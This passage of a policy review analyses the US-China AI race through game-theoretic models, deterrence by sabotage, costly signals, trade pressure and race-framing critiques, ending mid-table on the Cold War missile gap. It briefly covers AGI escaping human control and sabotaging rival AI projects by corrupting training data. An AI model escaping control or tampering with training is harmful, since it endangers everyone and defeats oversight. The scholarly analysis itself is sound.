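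| | *B* = 8, rival holds back | *B* = 8, rival accelerates | *B* = 2, rival holds back | *B* = 2, rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 3 |
| **Accelerate** | 8.5 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

When *B* is 2, only the treatment of the loser has changed. The technology is no more dangerous, and accelerating improves a country's chances by the same amount. With these numbers, the incentive to break a mutual agreement disappears at *B* = 6, so a winner that could credibly promise its rival more than that would remove it.

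Removing that incentive does not guarantee restraint. In the coordination game, a country should hold back only if it thinks the probability of its rival holding back is above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*. This threshold is 50 per cent at *B* = 8 and 75 per cent at *B* = 7. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course on its own, so distrust alone can keep the race going.

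This result depends on the assumption that one careless country does as much harm as two, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that later work could relax. If a second careless country added more than 0.5 to the harm in the game with *B* = 8, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Accidents might add that much, since two careless projects give two chances for something to go wrong. It is less plausible if the main worry is that the first AGI will escape control, because then the second project may hardly matter.

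### Restraint over time

Real governments can change their minds from year to year, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a race played in rounds, each with a fixed chance that AGI will arrive. The countries agree to keep to the normal pace, and if either cheats, both accelerate from then on.

Suppose that income before AGI arrives is the same at either pace. A country that cheats gains only if AGI arrives before the other country responds, but cheating guarantees that it eventually incurs the loss *c*. The agreement therefore holds if the gain times the chance that AGI arrives within one round is less than *c*. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the gain was 2 and the loss was 1, so the agreement holds if that chance is below one half. A round is in effect the time needed to detect cheating and respond, which is why supporters of restraint care so much about monitoring.

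Income earned before AGI arrives can undermine the agreement. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, and both countries could earn 0.1 more per round by accelerating, cheating becomes worthwhile again. That gain is one-hundredth of the prize for coming first, but the countries can expect to collect it for many rounds. A government that relies on AI for economic growth may therefore find restraint hard to sustain even if it takes the eventual danger seriously.

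Repeated play does not promote cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding repeated play made the competition worse, as did the prospect of sudden "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation became possible only when Root added risks to both countries that accumulate over time.

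In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two AI companies that can continuously adjust how fast they advance. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than AI can advance at top speed. Whenever the more capable company's AI is beyond what that knowledge can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can avoid this risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety knowledge does, but they then give up some growth.

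Suppose that when both companies race, each one's profits grow by 10 per cent a year, and that safety knowledge advances at 40 per cent of top speed. If they pace together, their profits grow by 4 per cent a year. They can prefer this only if racing carries a risk of disaster equivalent to at least 6 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of the two strategies, only racing can last when the risk is low, either can last when it is moderate, and only pacing can last when it is high. Faster progress in safety and greater concern for the future both favour pacing.

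Two of their results are a problem for anyone who hopes to combine restraint with a lasting lead. In the pacing strategy they study, the leader waits while the company that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Pacing also becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide what they have built until they release it, because a cheater can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

### How costly a catastrophe would have to be

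In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for a moratorium on superintelligence to serve a state's own interest. Two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Another, Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the article by Rendall and colleagues, so the agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

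Each of two states either races or pauses. A racing state that comes first has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a pausing state that comes first is completely safe. A safe victory is worth 1. A state that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be larger than 1. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, disaster could be no worse than total defeat.

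How much racing improves a state's chance of winning depends on *σ*, a measure of uncertainty. If two equally capable states choose the same policy, each wins half the time. If only one races and *σ* is 0.2, its chance of winning is 1/(1 + *e*^(−0.15/0.2)), or 0.679, and the pausing state's chance is 0.321.

If the winner takes everything, *W* is 1 and a loser gets nothing. When its rival pauses, a state can expect 0.5 if it also pauses and 0.679 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) if it races. These payoffs are equal when *C* is about 0.76, so the state prefers to pause once the loss from catastrophe exceeds about three-quarters of the value of the prize.

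Pausing is less attractive when the rival races. A state that pauses can then expect 0.321 − 0.679 × 0.15*C*, and one that races can expect 0.425 − 0.15*C*, so pausing is better only when *C* exceeds about 2.16. Unlike in the RAND model, a state that holds back alone reduces the danger. It still wins almost a third of the time, and because its own AI would be safe, the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 to about 10 per cent. A sufficiently frightened state therefore pauses even if it expects its rival to race.

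If *W* is 0.7, the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, and the two thresholds fall to about 0.23 and 1.22. As with *B* in the RAND model, restraint becomes more attractive when the loser fares better.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. Both states race in "Preemption", both pause in "Safe Harmony", and they are in a coordination game in "Trust". In "Subversion", which occurs when one state is ahead, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the weaker state races because it sees a chance to overtake. The table applies their formulas, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.2, to two equal states and to a pair in which the leader would win 73 per cent of the time if both chose the same policy.

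| Cost of catastrophe (*C*) | Two equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.70** | Both race | Both race |
| **0.70 to 0.76** | Both race | Leader pauses, rival races |
| **0.76 to 1.57** | Both pause or both race | Leader pauses, rival races |
| **1.57 to 2.16** | Both pause or both race | Both pause |
| **Above 2.16** | Both pause | Both pause |

One state's lead can help or hinder a pause. When the cost *C* exceeds 1.57, two unequal states pause without needing to trust each other, because the leader would pause in any case and the weaker state prefers to join it. Between 0.76 and 1.57, equal states could agree to pause, but the weaker of two unequal states keeps racing. In that range, if China is behind, Beijing's fear of catastrophe matters more than Washington's. Reducing the winner's advantage, *W*, to 0.7 roughly halves the cost at which the weaker state stops racing,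 from 1.57 to 0.80.

The thresholds are sensitive to *σ*. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, though in the formula it measures how far luck decides the race. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, a lone racer wins 82 per cent of the time and the thresholds for equal states rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 1.59 and 8.86. This weakens the view that fear will bring rivals together in time. As superintelligence comes closer, governments may see more clearly how to build it, which would lower *σ* and make speed matter more just as the danger became most serious.

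### What leaders believe about the risk

The 15 per cent risk estimate is based on judgement. Roussel and colleagues cite typical expert estimates of about a 5 per cent chance of human extinction and argue that the chance of some catastrophe, including a permanent loss of control, must be higher. In a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

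Political leaders act on their own estimates of the risk, which may be much lower. Suppose a government in the winner-takes-all case believes racing would improve its chance of winning as much as before but carry only a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. The thresholds for equal states then rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 4.3 and 9.6. A government that considers catastrophe ten times as bad as victory is good would still pause under either threshold. If it put the risk at 1 per cent, the thresholds would be about 25 and 54, and it would race.

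Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They cite open letters by leading scientists, polls in which most Americans see AI as a threat to humanity, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the safety institutes that several governments then set up. This evidence shows that the subject has become respectable, but most of the government measures date from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration made winning the race its stated aim. Polls are also a poor guide to *C*, because people who tell a pollster they are worried about extinction are mostly saying how likely they think it is, while in the model the likelihood is fixed at 15 per cent and only the cost varies.

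### A rule for building alone

A philosophy teacher's essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, offers a simpler calculation that leaves both quantities open. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each gets 0. Victory is worth *W* and defeat costs the same amount. With probability *q*, whoever builds it loses control, and both sides lose *D*. A state that builds alone can therefore expect

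(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*,

which is less than 0 once *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, building alone stops paying at a risk of 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1 per cent.

The essay answers Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, who wrote that mutual deterrence cannot work for AI unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the formula, that threshold is right only if doom would be no worse than victory would be good. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more, so by their own estimates a mutual agreement could be in each side's interest.

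The formula does not address another of Ash's arguments. A country that refrains from using its nuclear weapons can still retaliate if another country uses theirs, but a country that has stopped work on superintelligence cannot retaliate against one that secretly completes it. Aschenbrenner likewise thinks that arms control would be unstable because cheating would be easy and the reward enormous.

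If the rival builds, a state that also builds has an even chance of victory or defeat and an expected payoff of −*qD*. If it holds back instead, its expected payoff is −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is always worse. It should hold back only if it puts the probability of the rival's restraint above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a government that puts the risk at 12 per cent has to be 81 per cent confident that the rival will hold back. At a risk of 20 per cent, 44 per cent is enough. An agreement becomes possible once the risk passes the essay's threshold, but near the threshold each side still needs to be almost certain of the other's restraint.

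### Careful development or no development

How badly a loser fares determines whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma in the RAND model but not in this essay, because the two define restraint differently. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that one country will build AGI even if both keep to the normal pace, so a country that cooperates may still lose. In this essay, restraint means that nobody builds AGI, and a loser's fate affects only how much trust is needed.

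Roussel and colleagues call their mutual pause a "moratorium", but it also ends with a winner. Both states keep developing superintelligence with full precautions, and one of them eventually gains the whole advantage of having it. They show that two rivals might agree to develop superintelligence carefully, which is weaker than showing that they might agree to do without it.

An outright ban would probably be harder to keep than a mutual pause, judging by their own numbers. Suppose again that the states are equal and *W* = 1, and that each values a world without superintelligence at 0.5, the same as an even chance of a safe victory. A state that breaks a mutual pause wins 68 per cent of the time, because its rival is still working. A state that breaks a ban undetected wins for certain. At a 15 per cent risk, it can expect 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which drops to 0.5 only when *C* reaches 2.33, compared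 with 0.76 for the mutual pause.

Even full precautions may not remove all the risk from development. If a pausing state still had a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe when it came first, the 0.76 figure would rise to about 1.5. Cheating would then add less to the existing danger, so governments would need to fear catastrophe more before they kept the agreement.

The slowdown that Amodei and other executives requested in September 2026 resembles the mutual pause because development would continue. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. Governments would have to fear catastrophe more, or trust each other more, to adopt this prohibition than to agree to a slowdown.

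## The view that threats and reassurance can hold rivals back

Two governments that neither fear catastrophe nor trust each other enough to stop may still hold back if the incentives change. Strategists who take this view accept that states will keep competing, and look for threats that would make a bid for dominance fail and promises that would make a rival's success less frightening. In the two games, a threat lowers *T*, the value of racing alone, while reassurance raises *S*, the value of holding back alone. Threats and reassurance work best together, because a state has little reason to comply with a threat if it expects to suffer anyway.

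### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Under MAIM, a state does not make an all-out attempt at superintelligence because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The rivals have a motive whether or not they expect that state to keep control of its AI, since an escaped system would endanger everyone and an obedient one would leave them at its owner's mercy.

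Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban, such as hacking. They also reject an American crash programme because, like Katzke and Futerman, they expect China to notice and counter it. In their view, the standoff already exists in rough form and does not depend on a long treaty negotiation. Ordinary AI would continue to develop and spread, and they hope states would eventually build superintelligence slowly and under joint supervision.

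The threat of sabotage deters racing only if sabotage is likely enough to succeed. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Suppose rivals disable a project with probability *d*, and a disabled project leaves its owner with 1. Racing alone is then worth 4 − 3*d*, which is less than restraint if *d* exceeds one-third. If victory is worth 10 instead of 4, *d* must exceed 78 per cent. To carry out the threat, a rival must notice the project, decide that it has gone too far and succeed in disabling it. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, all three have a 51 per cent chance, which is enough to deter a race for a prize worth 4 but not one worth 10. The threat is therefore weakest against a government that thinks victory would be decisive.

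Noticing the bid may be the easiest step for now. Hendrycks and colleagues think a spy could get into most companies through a single undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program. They advise against trying to secure American laboratories against the most capable foreign spies, partly because more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and such strict security would drive many of them abroad. Imperfect security helps their scheme because it lets each side see that the other is not making a bid. Inspections could provide the same assurance if rivals found a way to conduct them without giving up secrets.

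Saboteurs could disable a project in several ways. Insiders or hackers could corrupt the training data, and because training runs are unpredictable, the engineers might never notice the interference. An open cyberattack could shut down a data centre's cooling or power. Missile strikes would be the last resort. A state could bury its data centres, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

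The historical record is less encouraging. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three precedents: Allied sabotage of Germany's wartime nuclear project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. North Korea still built the bomb. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran, came to light in 2010, but it had not ended the nuclear programme, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran and North Korea were also far weaker than the United States. A closer parallel to the present rivalry is the early 1960s, when American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this as evidence that leaders contemplate such attacks, but the United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

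Specialists disagree about how likely an attack on an AI project would be. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think an attack most likely, and a group led by Zachary Burdette among those who think it least likely.

A state that is willing to attack still has to decide when to do it. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on the next generation of AI. But automation increases gradually, so a company could automate 70 per cent of its research one year and 80 per cent the next without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. The proposal also lets any rival that considers the risk unacceptable act on its own judgement, so the most nervous state sets the limit. That might make everyone careful, or it might lead to an attack on a data centre that was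 only running chatbots.

To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree in advance on a ladder of responses, from spying up to missile strikes, and to build data centres far from cities. They would also expand the stock of cyberattacks so that missiles would not be needed. The most covert methods are poor deterrents, however, because a government that thinks its training run failed by accident has no reason to abandon the next one. Secrecy also protects the saboteur. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that threats of retaliation are much weaker when the victim cannot tell who attacked.

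Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see an advantage in the scheme because states that threaten each other's projects slow each other down instead of speeding each other up, as they would in a race. But they worry that better defences could make hacking and other covert sabotage useless, leaving only the threat of a missile strike, which is hard to believe and would be disastrous if carried out. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. The United States left that treaty in 2002. Companies also have ordinary reasons to improve their defences, such as keeping out criminals, and AI that finds security flaws helps them do it.

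Deterrence by sabotage is more useful when agreements are weak, because it relies on fear rather than trust, although a pact against fortification would be as weak as any other. A shift in power makes this kind of deterrence both more necessary and more dangerous. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's work well enough. A state that is falling behind may expect to lose that ability, which gives it a reason to strike early. Deterrence by sabotage is least workable under an acute threat of war, because a government could easily mistake a sabotaged power station for the start of an invasion.

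### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

Patell and Guest consider the leading state, which wants to avoid such an attack. They ask how the United States could convince a rival that it would not threaten the rival's survival even if AI gave it a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja had dismissed the idea in a 2025 defence of MAIM, writing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

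They identify two obstacles. First, power would shift. Trade, alliances and fear of retaliation restrain the United States today, but they might matter little to a country that could defeat everyone else. Second, intentions change. A new president may not share the last one's aims, and leaders who sincerely reject domination may reconsider once they could achieve it.

In a simple model, the amount of doubt a rival can tolerate depends on how bad a preventive war would be compared with subjugation. Let *V* be what the rival would lose if the United States used a decisive advantage against it, *c* what it would lose in a preventive war, and *p* the probability that the United States would use the advantage. The expected loss from waiting is *pV*, so the rival is willing to wait as long as *p* is no greater than *c*/*V*. If war would be one-fifth as bad as subjugation, the rival can tolerate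 a 20 per cent risk. Even an honest president could not reassure it if there were a 30 per cent chance that the next president would be aggressive enough to use the advantage.

Promises are easy to make, so states try to make theirs believable by backing them with losses or penalties. Patell and Guest take four kinds of these "costly signals" from research on international relations.

| Cost | When the state pays | Example | What a state that secretly wants to dominate does |
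|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that is embarrassing to break | Keeps the promise if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from domination |
| **Sunk** | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops | Pays, then breaks the promise |
| **Instalment** | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | Pays, then breaks the promise |
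| **Reducible** | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Leaving assets with a third party | Keeps the promise if the deposit is at least as large as the gain |

A country can show that it is willing to fight by taking on a sunk cost, such as mobilising troops, but it cannot show restraint this way. Suppose a preventive war by a rival would cost the United States 10, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive US government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. An aggressive government would therefore make any payment that a restrained one would, so the rival cannot tell from the payment which kind of government it faces.

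Tying hands and reducible costs can work even if the rival never learns which type of government it faces, because a penalty of 50 or more gives either type a reason to keep the promise. Making the penalty that large is difficult. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country that dominated the world would have less need for a good reputation abroad.

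Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could back its promise with a deposit by keeping many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and using them remotely. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so the penalty would not depend on anyone's disapproval. However, advanced AI might make the United States so rich that it could afford to lose them. It might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time.

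### Removing the option

Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use a decisive advantage. Developers might build AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to. But users still find ways to make AI systems do what their developers have forbidden, and a system with general scientific ability may make discoveries that have military uses. A system that refuses to design weapons might also help build a successor that will design them. To prevent this, developers would have to lock in the goals of every later generation, which would make any mistake in those goals hard to correct. The rival would also need proof that the United States was not hiding another advanced system.

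Another possibility is to restrict the weapons themselves. An "active shield" would fire only after an enemy attacked. Such weapons would have to make up a large part of the arsenal. They would also have to reliably distinguish real attacks from fake ones, since their own operators might fake an attack to unlock them. A missile that switched itself off on entering the rival's airspace would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location. Penalties could also be automatic. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a complaint of serious violations would bring back United Nations sanctions after a set period unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

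These ideas are speculative, and Patell and Guest doubt that the United States would accept the more drastic ones today. Developers could more easily write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI should behave. Congress could demand a greater say over first strikes, though it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as an operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might involve no members of the armed forces and end within a week, so a similar definition might not cover it. New rules for such weapons could also alarm a rival, which might take them as a sign that the weapons would soon be deployed.

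### When partial reassurance is enough

No single measure would reassure a rival that was sure of both American superiority and American hostility, but Patell and Guest think real governments will be less certain. A rival may doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to gain one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. Suppose the rival gives each of the first two a 50 per cent chance, treats them as independent, and can tolerate a 20 per cent risk that all three are true. It will wait even if it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the United States would use the advantage this way, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.2. If the rival were certain of the first two, the United States would have to reduce that 80 per cent to 20 per cent to keep it waiting.

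Regular diplomacy and a few weak signals might therefore be enough while the technology remains uncertain. They would be less adequate if the United States came visibly closer to a decisive advantage, so a government that waits for an emergency before offering reassurance will find it harder to give. The reassurance may not have to last forever, since a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to feel safe only until then.

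The condition *p* ≤ *c*/*V* assumes that a preventive attack always works. If it works with probability *s*, the rival can tolerate a risk of up to *c*/(*sV*). In the earlier example, a 50 per cent chance of failure doubles the tolerable risk from 20 to 40 per cent. This conflicts with MAIM, because easy and reliable cyberattacks lower *c* and raise *s*, which makes a bid for dominance less attractive but also leads a frightened state to attack on weaker suspicions.

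Reassurance is more necessary in an unstable world and usually harder to provide. Every abandoned treaty makes the next promise less believable. When power is shifting towards one state, its rivals fear it more and have less reason to trust what it says while it is still weak. A government that already expects war loses little more by fighting now, so *c* falls and it tolerates less risk. An even spread of power helps, because no state then seems close to a decisive advantage.

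### Trade pressure for a mutual slowdown

Threats can involve trade instead of sabotage. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get both sides to slow down. Eighteen months earlier, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) had proposed that the two countries jointly back a single laboratory.

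A trade penalty makes breaking a mutual slowdown unprofitable if the penalty is larger than the gain from racing alone, *T* − *R*. In the prisoner's dilemma that gain is 1, but it rises to 7 if victory is worth 10. A government that expects to dominate the world will not stop racing because it loses some exports. One that wants AI mainly for economic growth might, so trade pressure could influence governments that the fear of catastrophe does not deter.

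The threat also has to be believable, which is difficult when restricting trade hurts the country that does it. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) recounts that the United States has tightened its controls on advanced chips since October 2022 and that China has responded with curbs on critical minerals. In July 2025, Washington lifted its restrictions on one Nvidia chip, the H20, as part of a trade arrangement. The researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that officials were reluctant to impose new controls because Beijing might cut off rare earths (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It is also harder to threaten a country with the loss of goods it is already refusing. According to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, China's internet regulator was telling companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, while American farmers were missing out on billions of dollars in soybean sales.

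Pressure also fails if the target does not believe that compliance will end it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as caught between making deals over technology controls and enforcing them strictly. If the controls are meant to preserve an American lead, China has no reason to expect relief in return for slowing down. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan called for both chip controls and a crackdown on China's remote use of data centres abroad. Chinese experts told Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Salib and Goldstein take this suspicion seriously, starting from the premise that China will reject permanent inferiority.

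The columnist Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, proposes keeping safety talks separate from the economic contest so that neither side can use existential risks as bargaining chips. This would make talks easier to begin but would remove a means of enforcing an agreement. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations recommends limited talks alongside maximum pressure, because its author doubts that China would keep strong commitments. If that doubt is justified, the United States would need penalties it could still impose if China broke an agreement, but a government already applying maximum pressure has few left.

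Trade penalties are more useful for enforcing agreements that are otherwise weak, but they work less well when war seems possible, because each country then tries to stop depending on the other. If China learns to make its own advanced chips, the United States will have less to withhold, so a threat to cut off chips may be more effective now than in a few years.

### Resilience at any speed

All these proposals try to influence a rival's decisions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead focus on surviving whatever the rival decides. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND, they propose that the United States make the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient, and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons as these evolve. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it. Its name recalls Cold War nuclear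 forces that could ride out a first strike and still retaliate, which made such a strike less tempting.

Resilience supports restraint indirectly by raising *S*, the value of being left behind. In the earlier coordination game, raising *S* from −7 to 1 lowers the confidence a state needs in its rival's restraint from 90 to 50 per cent. Resilience also lowers *s*, the chance that a preventive attack succeeds, so a worried rival has less reason to try one.

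This puts the strategy at odds with MAIM, which depends on the largest AI projects being easy to sabotage. A government might protect the data centres that serve banks and hospitals and leave those that train the most advanced models exposed, but the same chips can often do both jobs. Resilience also offers limited protection if a rival loses control of its AI, because the danger would no longer come from a government that threats or failed attacks could discourage. And some countermeasures would look offensive, because a tool that can disable an enemy's AI during an attack can probably disable it beforehand.

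Of the four approaches, resilience depends least on a stable world, because it requires no treaty and no accurate judgement of a rival's intentions. It therefore becomes more valuable when agreements fail or the risk of war rises. A rapid shift in power is harder to prepare for, because defenders may face weapons that nobody has yet invented.

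## The view that talk of a race helps to create one

Strategies based on threats, reassurance or resilience all assume that a rival is racing or soon will be. Some critics doubt that such a rival exists and argue that much of the pressure to hurry comes from companies, officials and armed services within each country, which gain when people believe a foreign competitor is close behind. A government that shares this belief may then act in ways that give the other side a reason to race.

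### How a description can come true

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They thought the talk had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. But they wanted researchers to look for descriptions that would encourage collaboration instead. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) also argued that the "AI arms race" story was mistaken and brought risks of its own.

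On this view, the process begins when officials or companies describe a rival as racing. They present regulation as a handicap, and their government weakens its rules and spends more. The rival's government notices the speeches and the spending, concludes that it is in a race, and responds. Its response seems to confirm the original description, even if that description was false at first.

Talk of a race can help to create one if the rivals are in a coordination game. In the first example, a state held back only if it was more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would. Suppose China puts the chance of American restraint at 60 per cent and holds back. If American speeches about dominance lower that figure to 40 per cent, China races, and the United States then has good reason to race too, although both would have preferred mutual restraint. The critics' argument is less persuasive in a prisoner's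 dilemma, where each state has reason to race whether or not it trusts its rival. Even there, hostile talk could add to the danger by raising enmity.

### Who gains from the story

Companies have long used the story of a race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 Transformer article that draws on a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, recounts a pitch that Sam Altman of OpenAI made to American intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch.

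In 2018, when the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg about a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), his notes for the hearing also included the claim that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. By 2025, OpenAI was citing China to support every proposal in its advice to the Trump administration, including looser copyright rules for training data. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

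Armed services and their suppliers can gain as well. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while the software companies Palantir and Scale AI warned about China and won large defence contracts. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that American AI companies may also win support from other governments that want to compete.

Officials have used the idea of a race to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, they cited it as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, a policy Anthropic supported. Under President Trump, David Sacks argued that winning meant getting the world to use American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, agreed with Sacks, and like Anthropic it held a view of how to win that suited its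 own business.

An interested party can still be right, but its warnings carry little information if it would probably give them even if they were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing to superintelligence. Companies that want contracts would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. Hearing them say it should raise the official's estimate only to about 33 per cent.

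The critics also have connections. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and funded two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's policy on chips. However, the Transformer article criticised a policy that its funder had helped to shape.

### Regulation as a handicap

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, examines how rivalry leads to weaker rules. In what Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", governments assume that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. This makes sense only if a short burst of speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow development enough to matter, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are wrong, but rejecting any one of them is reason enough to doubt the policy.

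American politicians and companies have made the argument openly. Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the administration that state laws could weaken both the economy and national security. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries who did not share the country's values, but three years later he asked for a slowdown.

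Abiri calls this argument "nearly irresistible", and it can make regulation harder to pass, but it does not always win in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Chinese leaders have used similar language. Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in 2025 the computer scientist Gao Wen described AI in the *People's Daily* as a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. When the government issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a licensing requirement from the draft. The relaxation was narrow, because the government kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Abiri attributes the change to the pressure of the race but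 admits that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. The government might have made the same change simply because it wanted a profitable industry.

The most direct evidence that American talk of a race affects Chinese debates is a remark from July 2025. The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, a few days before an AI conference in Shanghai. At a meeting there, Sacks of New America heard a Chinese participant say that the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One anonymous remark cannot show that Chinese policy changed, but it shows how the plan could weaken the people in China most likely to favour restraint.

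Actions probably do more than speeches to create a race. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation each provoke more of the other, and warns that a cornered China might look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the chip restrictions were at least as likely to have encouraged Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

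### The missile gap

The United States had already once persuaded itself that it was behind in a race when it was ahead. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched Sputnik. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many of these missiles the Soviets would soon have ready to fire. The table combines figures from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) with figures from the individual armed services.

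| Estimate | Date it applied to | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint estimate, December 1957** | Mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 |
| **Joint estimate, February 1960** | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| **Air Force, 1960** | Mid-1961 | About 200 |
| **Army and Navy, 1960** | Mid-1961 | About 50 |
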